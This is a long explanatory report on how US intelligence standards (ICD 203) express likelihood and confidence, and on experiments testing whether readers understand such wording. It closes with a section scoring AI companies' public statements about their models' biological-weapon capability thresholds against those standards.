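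Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences does not guarantee a sensible judgment. The university's note gives a hypothetical example in which Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and the analysts have low confidence in that judgment, a combination the note calls nonsensical. To see why, suppose the analysts have one report of an invasion plan and think there is a 50 percent chance that the source made it up. If the report is genuine, they put the chance of invasion at 98 percent, and if it is false, at 10 percent. The overall chance is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 10, or 54 percent. Their doubt about the source has already lowered the likelihood from "almost certain" to "roughly even chance".

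The confidence level is still useful because it indicates how far the estimate may move. Once someone checks the source, 54 percent will become either 98 or 10. Another team might reach 54 percent from years of good reporting that points both ways, and no single check would change its estimate much. Low confidence is also easier to reconcile with a low probability. Most countries do not invade their neighbours in a given week, so an analyst with no reports about Sylvania could reasonably call an invasion very unlikely and admit to knowing little.

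### Sources, assumptions and alternatives

ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards, and the rules on probability and confidence belong to just one of them. Two of the others, on relevance to the reader and on the use of charts and images, have little to do with whether a threat claim is sound. The rest do. An invented judgment about Sylvania shows how an analyst might meet them:

> Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia this month. We have moderate confidence in this judgment. Satellite images from this week show four divisions at the border, but our only report on the leaders' intentions comes from a source with second-hand access. We assume that Sylvania would not move so many troops as a bluff. If that is wrong, an invasion this month is unlikely. The troops may instead be there for an exercise, in which case we would expect them to leave within two weeks. Last month, before the divisions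 arrived, we judged an invasion unlikely.

The standards require analysts to describe their sources and explain any weaknesses. The factors ODNI lists include a source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information, and whether someone may be trying to deceive the collectors. ODNI also strongly encourages a summary of all the sources that tells the reader which ones matter most to the main judgments. Writing only "multiple sources" would not be enough, because the reader could not tell whether they all had the same access or repeated one another.

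The sentence about bluffing states a linchpin assumption. ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that analysts use to frame or support an argument, and judgments as conclusions they draw from intelligence, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong. A reader who knows something about Sylvania's habits can then challenge the weakest step without disputing the satellite images. Layering also becomes harder to hide, because a writer who builds on an earlier judgment should disclose how much depends on it.

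The exercise is an alternative hypothesis, and the departure of the troops is an indicator, meaning something that would change the judgment if collectors saw it. ODNI considers alternatives especially important when uncertainty is large or when an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Kent suggested adding a few words about such events, but under the directive writers should describe the unlikely outcome, estimate how likely it is, state the assumptions behind it and identify what would make it more likely.

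The final sentence of the invented judgment explains a change of view. Under the standards, analysts should say whether a major judgment repeats an earlier one, changes it or is their first on the subject. They should also say which new information or reasoning led to it, and avoid stock phrases. Without this explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a judgment changed because the enemy did something or because the analysts reconsidered old evidence. Analysts should also tell readers when two agencies differ significantly.

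All this could encourage analysts to hedge until nobody can prove them wrong. The directive's accuracy standard discourages this: analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and they should be as precise as they can about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. "Sylvania could invade at some point" is too vague about all three. "Sylvania probably will invade this month" is more precise, and readers can check at the end of the month whether the invasion happened.

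These standards allow some flexibility. ODNI uses "must" for the probability terms and for keeping confidence and probability in separate sentences, but mostly "should" for sources, assumptions and alternatives. Analysts may also adapt the standards to a report's purpose and the time available. An overnight note on a coup does not need the same treatment as an estimate that took six months to write, although the Iraq estimate shows what can go wrong when an important paper has a short deadline.

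### Key judgments and the explanatory box

An estimate begins with its key judgments, followed by the arguments and evidence. ICD 203 requires "a clear main analytic message up front", though it does not prescribe this format. If a report makes several judgments, the writers should draw the main message from all of them together. Some readers stop after the key judgments, so those judgments have to convey the uncertainty on their own.

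The National Intelligence Council put a text box headed "What We Mean When We Say" in all its papers to make their wording easier to interpret. The box explained the probability terms and confidence levels that the writers had used, and the criteria for each. According to the university's note, the box was one of the first attempts to carry out the 2004 law's requirement to express uncertainty properly. Fingar says that he and David Gordon, who ran the council, decided to make the new standards conspicuous in its papers because they expected Congress to judge the reform by them, especially after Iraq.

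The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program had such an explanation, but readers were still confused. Kristan Wheaton, who taught intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University, examined the wording in *Looking at the Fine Print*. In one judgment the agencies expressed high confidence that Iran "will not be technically capable" of obtaining the plutonium for a bomb until around 2015. The sentence gives a confidence level but no probability, and "will not" implies a certainty that nobody can have about the future. The agencies used similar language about the past, assessing with high confidence that until autumn 2003 Iranian military bodies "were working under government direction" on nuclear weapons. According to the explanatory page, "we assess" introduces an estimate, but "were working" reads like a fact.

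Wheaton considered three possible meanings of "high confidence" here and found a problem with each. It might describe how sure the analysts felt, but psychologists have found that people grow more confident as they collect information even when their accuracy stays the same. It might be a loose synonym for "very likely", but the explanatory page distinguished confidence from likelihood. He thought the agencies came closest to meaning something like the margin of error in an opinion poll, but a pollster's margin applies to a figure, and the Iran sentence had no figure or even a probability word. He concluded that either he did not understand the agencies' usage or they did not understand it themselves.

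Under the current standards, analysts could write that Iran "almost certainly will not" be able to produce enough plutonium by that date, then give their confidence and the reasons for it in another sentence. The original sentence gave a confidence level but no likelihood, so it would not have broken the ban on combining the two in one sentence. It would fall short of a different provision, which says analysts should indicate both how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgment.

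Wheaton also cites a thesis by Mike Lyden, a graduate student, that compared forty years of estimates with what happened. Estimates with probability words were right about 75 percent of the time, and those with words of certainty about 50 percent. Wheaton gave these figures from memory, and the two groups may have dealt with questions of different difficulty. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that analysts write "will" only when they know.

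### Reviews, training and the ombuds

A directive about wording has little effect unless someone reads the reports and objects to bad ones. The 2004 law barred the person responsible for analytic standards from being directly involved in producing any particular report. Under ICD 203, the deputy director for mission integration, a senior ODNI official, runs reviews across all the agencies, choosing subjects each year and sending out common rating criteria. Each agency must also review its own work against the standards and report to the deputy director annually.

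According to Fingar, the reviews started when he hired Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, a diplomatic historian at Georgetown University, to build a directorate for analytic integrity and standards, partly to show critics that outsiders would be involved. Her staff evaluated every agency's work on selected topics. They gave Congress a combined report and showed each agency's results only to that agency, with an offer of help. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the FBI were eager to accept. The arrangement made the reviews less threatening, but it prevented Congress from seeing which agency performed worst.

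The directorate also set up joint training for new analysts, which became known as Analysis 101. Smaller agencies generally welcomed it, but resistance at one of the largest was "almost insurmountable". In 2022, Congress required every agency to teach ICD 203 each year and certify to Congress whether all its analysts had taken the course. Agencies could at first combine this with other training. In December 2025, according to the current U.S. Code, Congress required a separate course that also teaches analysts how to report bias or political interference. The training requirement expires in December 2027.

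Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can go to the ODNI analytic ombuds, who counsels them in confidence, arbitrates disputes and can start an inquiry. Those at other agencies must first use their own agency's procedures, unless they believe these will not protect their confidentiality. Under the 2015 directive, the head of the standards group was also the ombuds, so analysts with a complaint about how that group applied the standards had to take it to the person who ran it. ODNI has since given the job to a senior executive who holds no other position in the office. That executive works independently but reports to the deputy director for mission integration.

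The December 2025 law also changed Congress's own oversight. It ended the director's annual briefing on the results of the reviews but kept a yearly report on complaints to the ombuds. The yearly report must now list every report that analysts complained about. Congress will therefore learn more about reports that drew complaints but may learn less about errors that nobody noticed. The Iraq estimate's claims about biological weapons would have been among the unnoticed errors, since no agency seriously disputed them.

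ICD 203 still requires the reviews, but the government has been shrinking the office that runs them, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, forced out Will Ruger, the deputy director for mission integration, according to Jewish Insider's *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger* (2026). By July, ODNI had little more than half of the roughly 2,000 staff it had in early 2025, according to congressional aides cited in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council, including the senior officers for Russia, China and Europe.

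Officials can also use the standards against conclusions they dislike. In August 2025 ODNI announced that a draft of its long-range *Global Trends* report violated tradecraft standards, and in the same sentence accused its writers of promoting an agenda that "ran counter to" the president's national security priorities. ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape their work to suit a policy, so disagreement with the president's priorities does not breach it. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for failing standards of tradecraft and political independence (Lyngaas 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*). The president's intelligence advisory board had identified the reports, and an internal review agreed. The CIA released only three of them, so outside readers cannot check whether the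 other 16 broke the rules. A former reviewer of the President's Daily Brief read the three and found clear judgments, cited evidence and no policy advice (*When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, The Contrarian).

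## Do readers understand probability words and confidence levels?

A directive can fix what analysts mean by "likely", but most of their readers have never studied it. Sherman Kent conceded this in 1964. In 1961, a loose phrase misled President Kennedy, who had asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to judge a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs privately put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but they told him in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017), the officer who wrote the report expected people to read this as "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable.

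### What analysts and officials thought the words meant

In the 1960s, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported an early test of Kent's worry on 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They gave each of 41 expressions a probability, in steps of ten points, or marked it as impossible to quantify. Wark counted an expression as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of respondents came within ten points of the most common answer and few refused to give a figure.

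| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points | Officials within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 59% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% | 54% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 55% |

Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed, including most of those close to Kent's grades. "Serious possibility", the phrase from the Yugoslav estimate, failed, with answers ranging from about 25 to 95 percent. "Believe" failed too, so an official who read "we believe" could not tell how likely the analysts thought something was. The Iraq estimate relied on similar verbs, "we judge" and "we assess". Policy officials also tended to attach lower odds to the expressions than analysts did, so they could take a warning less seriously than its writer intended.

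Wark's test was lenient, because two people could differ by 20 points and still count as agreeing. People who disliked putting numbers on words probably did not return the questionnaire, as he acknowledged, and nobody controlled the conditions in which the others filled it in. All the respondents worked with this kind of prose, so outsiders would probably agree less.

### The climate panel's scale

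Many of the later experiments on the public used the vocabulary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments. The IPCC attaches probability phrases to its findings and publishes a table that defines them. The right-hand column below shows the ranges that fitted American readers' understanding of four of these phrases, from research described later.

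| Phrase | IPCC definition | Range that fitted American readers |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Above 99% | Not measured |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not measured |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Below 1% | Not measured |

The panel's categories overlap, unlike the seven bands of ICD 203. "Likely" covers 66 to 100 percent, so a finding with a 95 percent chance of being true is both "likely" and "very likely". Many readers would assume that "likely" stops where "very likely" starts. However, the panel's scale has a phrase for chances below 1 in 100, which ICD 203 lacks.

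David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested whether the public reads these phrases as the panel intends. Their study, published in 2014, surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries (Verma, Howgego and Padma). Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave a number for the probability phrase in each. Some could open the panel's table through a link, and others saw the range in brackets beside the phrase. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 27 percent of best estimates fell within the panel's range with the link, and 40 percent did with the brackets. People given the link opened the table only about one time in eight.

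Readers took both "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean odds closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Most participants took one "very likely" statement, which meant a chance above 90 percent, to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham University. They also put the odds of "very unlikely" events too high. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, a table of definitions did not help. Without the table, 21 percent of best estimates were in range, compared with 19 percent with it and 30 percent when the sentence itself included the numbers. People's political views and beliefs about climate change were also correlated with the numbers they chose. A vague phrase lets readers interpret it to fit what they already think, which matters on any subject where opinions are strong.

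In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried fitting the scale to its readers. They took the numbers that more than 300 Americans had given for each phrase and set the boundary between neighbouring phrases where readers' preference switched from one to the other. The resulting ranges are in the right-hand column of the table. When they tested these ranges on other readers, 50 percent of British estimates and 45 percent of Australian ones fell within them, compared with 27 and 25 percent for the panel's own definitions. Part of the gain arises because some of the new ranges are wider, such as 75 to 100 percent instead of 90 to 100.

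Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with professionals. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, matched each of eight phrases. They built a scale from the answers and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' judgments matched the new scale 79 percent of the time, the American scale 53 percent and the British Defence Intelligence scale 56 percent. For most phrases other than the extreme ones, their judgments were closer to the American definitions than to the British ones.

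The analysts' answers at the ends of the scale are more worrying. On the American scale "remote" means 1 to 5 percent, but the Canadian analysts' best match for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, and they treated it as a synonym for "very unlikely". "Almost certainly" averaged about 84 percent and was nearly indistinguishable from "very likely". The sample was small and the answers varied greatly, so a few outliers may have pulled the averages towards the middle. But if trained analysts don't distinguish a 3 percent chance from a 15 percent chance, the scale is least reliable for rare disasters, where that difference may decide whether a government acts.

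Official bodies also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales on which "likely" means 66 to 90 percent at the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 percent at the IPCC and 60 to 90 percent at NATO. American intelligence analysts use it for 55 to 80 percent.

### Numbers beside the words

Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian. Participants read eight sentences from published American intelligence reports, such as one saying the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, they gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the authors meant. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent. If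 someone took it to mean 1 to 15 percent, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a combined span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase alone | 32% | 59% |
| A link to the table of definitions | 39% | 64% |
| Numbers that appeared under the mouse pointer | 40% | 65% |
| Numbers in brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

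Fewer than half of those who had the link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for about two of the eight sentences. An explanatory box like the one in National Intelligence Council papers has a similar weakness, because readers have to leave the sentence to consult it. Printing the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", worked much better. That test was easy, since readers only had to repeat the numbers, yet 18 percent of best estimates still fell outside the printed range. Some readers evidently substitute their own view of the odds for the writer's.

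Participants disagreed more about "unlikely" and "very unlikely" than about "likely" and "very likely". Negative phrases may also affect how readers judge the evidence. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants who read that an outcome was "unlikely" thought that scientists agreed less and had weaker evidence than did participants who read that it had "a small probability". Kent had noticed that "improbable" makes a grave danger easy to dismiss. These results suggest that such words can also make the analysis behind a warning look weaker than it is.

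Language models now also read and write probability phrases. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found that 19 models ranked eleven of these phrases in the same order as people do but mostly gave them higher probabilities. Disagreement was widest over "possible".

The research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret a probability word the same way each time, though some studies dispute this. But one reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent and another at least 75, and neither has any reason to notice the difference.

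### Are the probabilities worth conveying?

Whether readers understand analysts' probabilities matters little unless those probabilities are better than guesses. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian government unit had made over about six years. The forecasts were well calibrated, which means that events given a 75 percent chance happened about 75 percent of the time. The analysts erred mainly towards caution. The researchers pointed out in Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time.

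A later Canadian study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found the same good calibration and caution in a larger set of forecasts. The researchers could translate only 2,013 of the 3,622 forecasts into numbers. Even in reports by skilled forecasters, more than two in five predictions could not be scored for calibration, which makes them hard to learn from.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite bias, overconfidence, in 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 58 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the participants would have scored better by making every judgment less certain. The bias was similar for words and numbers, and for present facts and future events. Two minutes of training reduced it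 significantly.

These findings can both be right, because Friedman's officials answered survey questions on their own, while the Canadian forecasts appeared in finished intelligence reports. This difference suggests that the process behind a number matters as much as the number. If an official who has just been asked a question answers "very likely", that should perhaps be read as "slightly better than even". The record for American intelligence is mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and a study of 99 forecasts that were poorly calibrated overall.

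Fixed words could also make good forecasts less accurate by rounding them. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The questions covered events such as elections and North Korean nuclear tests. The researchers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between it and the outcome, so lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. They then moved every forecast to the middle of the probability band it fell in and scored it again. The table shows how much this worsened the average score.

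| Forecasters | Seven ICD 203 bands | Three bands (like confidence levels) | Two bands (like "we judge") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2 percent | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The losses in the last row are so large because the best forecasters often gave very high or very low probabilities and were right. If one of them gives an event a 2 percent chance and it does not happen, the forecast scores 0.0004. In a three-band system, the same forecast becomes about 17 percent and scores 0.028, about 70 times worse. On the median question, superforecasters lost 1.7 percent with seven bands and 55 percent with three.

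For most people, then, rounding forecasts to the seven bands loses almost no information. The loss becomes serious when a writer uses "high confidence" or "we assess" in place of a probability. The calculation also assumes that readers convert "likely" back into the middle of its band, and experiments on the public show that few do. Far more information seems to be lost when people read the words than when forecasts are rounded. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the data cannot show whether fine distinctions still add information to forecasts made several years ahead.

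### Words, numbers or both

People who prefer words to numbers argue that a number looks more scientific than the judgment behind it. The National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that precise figures "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asked how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than in expressing greater conviction. Some analysts also fear that precise figures will make them easier to blame.

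*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an article in The Cipher Brief by a former analyst, argues that seven probability bands are too many and proposes four. The writer reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they drafted or edited used the ICD 203 framework. By this account, analysts often write "likely" or "unlikely" because they find it more effective than giving specific percentages, and much of the best work happens in emails and phone calls, where a seven-point scale rarely fits. The article's complaint that analysts must judge odds to within five points is overstated, since the middle bands are 10 to 25 points wide. Its account of practice is a stronger objection, because a scale that analysts ignore does not help readers.

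Jeffrey Friedman argues in a 2019 book for stating probabilities as exact figures, such as 75 percent. A CIA officer reviewed the book under the pen name Heard. The review, *War and Chance* (Heard, 2019), reports that Friedman's tests on officers at the Naval War College cast doubt on the claim that numbers give decision-makers a false sense of precision. Friedman also found that advisers were blamed for neglecting uncertainty as often as for being specific about it. Heard was persuaded by much of this, but thought Friedman underrated how political decisions are. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, advisers gave President Obama different percentages for the chance that bin Laden was there. Obama treated the odds as fifty-fifty, although the estimates averaged about two in three.

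Numbers can also be ambiguous. Ho and colleagues note that people may read "70 percent" as at least 70, at most 70 or about 70. They recommend giving a phrase and a numerical range together, which lets a writer narrow the range when the evidence allows. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* also reports that researchers agree in criticising the use of probability words alone.

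Alan Barnes, who co-wrote the Canadian accuracy study, combined words and numbers in his own intelligence unit from 2004 to 2011. Analysts wrote sentences such as "It is very unlikely (1/10)" that a country would launch a war. Staff resisted at first, worried that readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to it and paid closer attention to their judgments. The evidence favours this approach, which adds a few characters per sentence and does not require readers to learn a scale. Its weakness is that ICD 203 permits it but does not require it.

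### The trouble with confidence levels

There is less reason to think readers understand confidence levels than probability words, because the analysts who assign confidence levels disagree about what they mean. The National Intelligence University paper written in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024 found that agencies agreed on the three grades but not on the criteria for assigning them. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies could therefore report different confidence levels even if they agreed about the evidence. Senior readers' complaints before the 2015 revision showed that they were confused too. Analysts also seemed to choose "moderate" for most products, which makes the grade much less informative.

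Confusion between confidence and probability goes back decades. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving a percentage for the chance that a judgment was right and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, then dropped the experiment. In 1984 a committee issued a table that matched likelihood phrases to probabilities but called it a "Confidence Level Table."

The confusion continued after the agencies adopted the present scale. In January 2017 they published an assessment of Russian interference in the American presidential election. It included the scale of likelihood terms, but Friedman and colleagues found none of those terms in its key judgments. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader would naturally conclude that the National Security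 Agency thought the claim less likely to be true, but it may only have thought the sourcing was weaker.

The university's authors set out four options.

- **Reinforce.** The agencies keep confidence levels but write one clear definition for everyone. They first run a trial that is allowed to fail, so that the new guidance does not meet the same resistance as the old.
- **Refine.** They rebuild the idea itself. Confidence levels descend from statistics, where a formula produces them, and analysts lost the formula when they borrowed the term.
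- **Replace.** They find another way to express how well evidence supports a judgment.
- **Do nothing.** They live with the present confusion.

The first option assumes that the concept is sound and only the instructions are bad, but the authors suspected that the concept was the problem. They developed the first two options much further than the others and asked colleagues to vote, so the paper makes a better case against confidence levels than for any replacement. Its evidence also comes from the agencies' own experience, not an experiment. The need that confidence levels are meant to meet still remains, because without some such grade, the commuter and the visitor who both think the bus has a 75 percent chance of being late would sound the same.

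### The origin of COVID-19

The American assessments of where COVID-19 came from show how the public responds to a low-confidence judgment about biology. President Biden asked the intelligence agencies to examine the question in 2021, and ODNI released an unclassified summary that August. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council judged with low confidence that the first human infection was most likely caused by natural exposure to an infected animal. The FBI judged with moderate confidence that a laboratory-associated incident was most likely. Analysts at three other agencies could not settle on either explanation. All the agencies agreed that the virus had not been developed as a biological weapon.

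The agencies had largely the same reports and scientific papers, and ODNI explained that they disagreed mainly about how to weigh them. They lacked what would have settled the question, such as clinical samples from the earliest cases and fuller cooperation from China. Low confidence here meant the evidence was too thin for a firm conclusion either way. An agency that put the probability of a natural origin at 55 percent and one that put it at 45 percent would have been on opposite sides, though their views were almost identical. Newspapers that counted the agencies on each side made them look convinced of opposing answers.

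Two agencies that had been undecided later took a position. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2023 that the Department of Energy had come to favour a laboratory incident, with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it "assesses with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, though it added that both explanations remained plausible. Officials told reporters that the CIA's change came from a fresh look at existing intelligence and not from new information. The review had started under the previous director, and the agency released its result two days after the Senate confirmed John Ratcliffe as director. Ratcliffe had long argued for a laboratory origin.

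The CIA's sentence would not have satisfied ICD 203 in an analytic report, because it put a likelihood and a confidence level together. "More likely" is also not one of the seven terms. If the two explanations are the only ones, it fits any probability above 50 percent, so it could stand for either of these:

> There is a roughly even chance that the pandemic had a research-related origin, and we lean slightly towards that explanation. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no direct evidence of the first infections.

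> The pandemic very likely had a research-related origin. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on a few uncorroborated reports.

A legislator would respond very differently to the two, and the announcement doesn't make clear which was closer to the CIA's view, though the agency's remark that a natural origin was still plausible suggests the first.

The Associated Press wrote in its headline that the CIA believed COVID "most likely originated from a lab" but had low confidence in its own finding. The CIA's "more likely than" had become "most likely", which sounds stronger, while "low confidence in its own finding" made the CIA sound as if it partly rejected its judgment. *The New York Times* wrote that the CIA "now favors" the laboratory theory, which was accurate but left the low confidence for the article itself. In April 2025, less than three months after the CIA's statement,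 the White House replaced the government's COVID information site with a page titled "Lab Leak: The True Origins of COVID-19". The page presented as fact what the CIA had judged with low confidence, though no new evidence had appeared to justify the change.

In March 2025 *Die Zeit* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had estimated in 2020 that there was an 80 to 95 percent probability that a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic. Readers could not misread those figures as they misread "likely", but the German government had kept the assessment secret, so outsiders could not judge the evidence behind it. In June 2025 a scientific advisory group of the World Health Organization concluded that the weight of the available evidence pointed to a spillover from animals. The group said it could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory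 accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

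## How are AI-bio claims worded now, measured against the standards?

Companies that build AI models may publish fifteen or twenty pages of biology test results with a major new model, but they tend to state their conclusion in words that fit almost any probability. German intelligence, by contrast, gave a numerical probability that COVID-19 came from a laboratory but kept its evidence secret.

Most of these conclusions appear in system cards, the documents in which a company reports how it tested a model before release. The company usually decides that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it has not, or that the company will act as though it had. A reader needs the threshold's definition to know what the company is claiming.

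### Where the companies draw their lines

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a level called High and a more dangerous one called Critical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* defines High for biology.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it must be able to do |
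|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly help them obtain and deploy known weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a novel weapon |
| OpenAI's High | A novice | Meaningfully help the novice create severe biological harm |

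All three name an actor, unlike many public warnings. But "significantly" and "meaningfully" have no stated threshold, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model qualifies. CB-2 is more exact, because someone could in principle check whether the team still needs the specialist.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record of changes in company policies, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new one requires the model to take the place of world-leading experts. Anthropic described this as a clarification, but helping a team is an easier test to pass than replacing its best expert, and Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 can probably help such a team. Under the older wording, as ConductAtlas summarises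 it, Anthropic would have found it harder to argue that the model was below the threshold.

### Ten statements

Four of the ten statements below come from companies announcing a new model or its safeguards, and a fifth comes from the same June 2026 card as one of the four. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains why the company put Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, in July 2025, and rated its newer models in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

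Outsiders made the other statements. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, published the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examines a judgment that Anthropic made in September 2026. Ken McCallum of MI5 and Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, appear in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a report in The Guardian. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* summarises the advocacy statement, which comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense.

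The table scores each statement together with the passage that explains it. For likelihood, "word only" means the writer used a term such as "unlikely" or "low" without a range.

| Statement | Event, actor, time | Likelihood | Confidence and basis | Assumptions | Alternatives | Change explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025: "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needs ASL-3 | Event, loosely | None | Doubt, no grade | None | Partly: may remove safeguards later | Yes |
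| OpenAI, July 2025: no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could help a novice do severe harm | Event, actor | None | Doubt, no grade | None | None | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026: Mythos 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Event, actor | Word only | Doubt with reasons, no grade | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Anthropic, June 2026: catastrophic risk from novel weapons is "low, but higher than for any previous model" | Event | Word only | "Significant uncertainty", no grade | Partly | None | Yes |
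| *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*: "unlikely" that the model crosses CB-2 | Event, actor | Word only | Basis, no grade | Partly | Partly | No |
| OpenAI, November 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol "meet" the High threshold | Event, actor | None | Basis, no grade | None | None | No |
| SecureBio, December 2026: no "distinct step change" in Astra's biological capabilities | Event, loosely | Not needed for a measurement | Basis, no grade | None | None | Yes |
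| Ken McCallum, October 2026: AI could ease terrorists' access to bioweapons | Event, actor | None | None | None | None | No |
| Commission on Biodefense: AI "can already design novel biological threats" | Event, time | None | None | None | None | No |
| Filippa Lentzos, 2026: AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it | Actor | None | None | None | None | No |

The last three claims come from a speech, a summary and an interview, where nobody expects a paragraph on sources, so their low scores matter less. But a legislator is at least as likely to encounter a claim in one of these forms as in a system card.

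None of the ten statements attaches a range to a probability, and none grades confidence as high, moderate or low. Several writers admit doubt without grading it. Nearly all of the statements also omit a time period. That does no harm when a company is describing what a model can do today, but it matters for a claim about catastrophe, because a 1 percent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 percent over a decade, and either could be called "low".

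The companies do best at naming an actor and comparing a model with the last one. In another card that June, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic named actors well by assessing two groups separately. It judged uplift to be "limited" for people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons, and expressed uncertainty about how far the model might speed up people who already have expertise.

### What "cannot rule out" means

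Anthropic's wording in May 2025 follows from a rule in its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must apply stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the staff have not yet determined that it is far enough below the threshold. The safeguards therefore apply, even without proof that a model is dangerous, unless the staff can show that it clearly is not. When the company's Frontier Red Team later wrote that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift, it was reporting that the staff could not show this.

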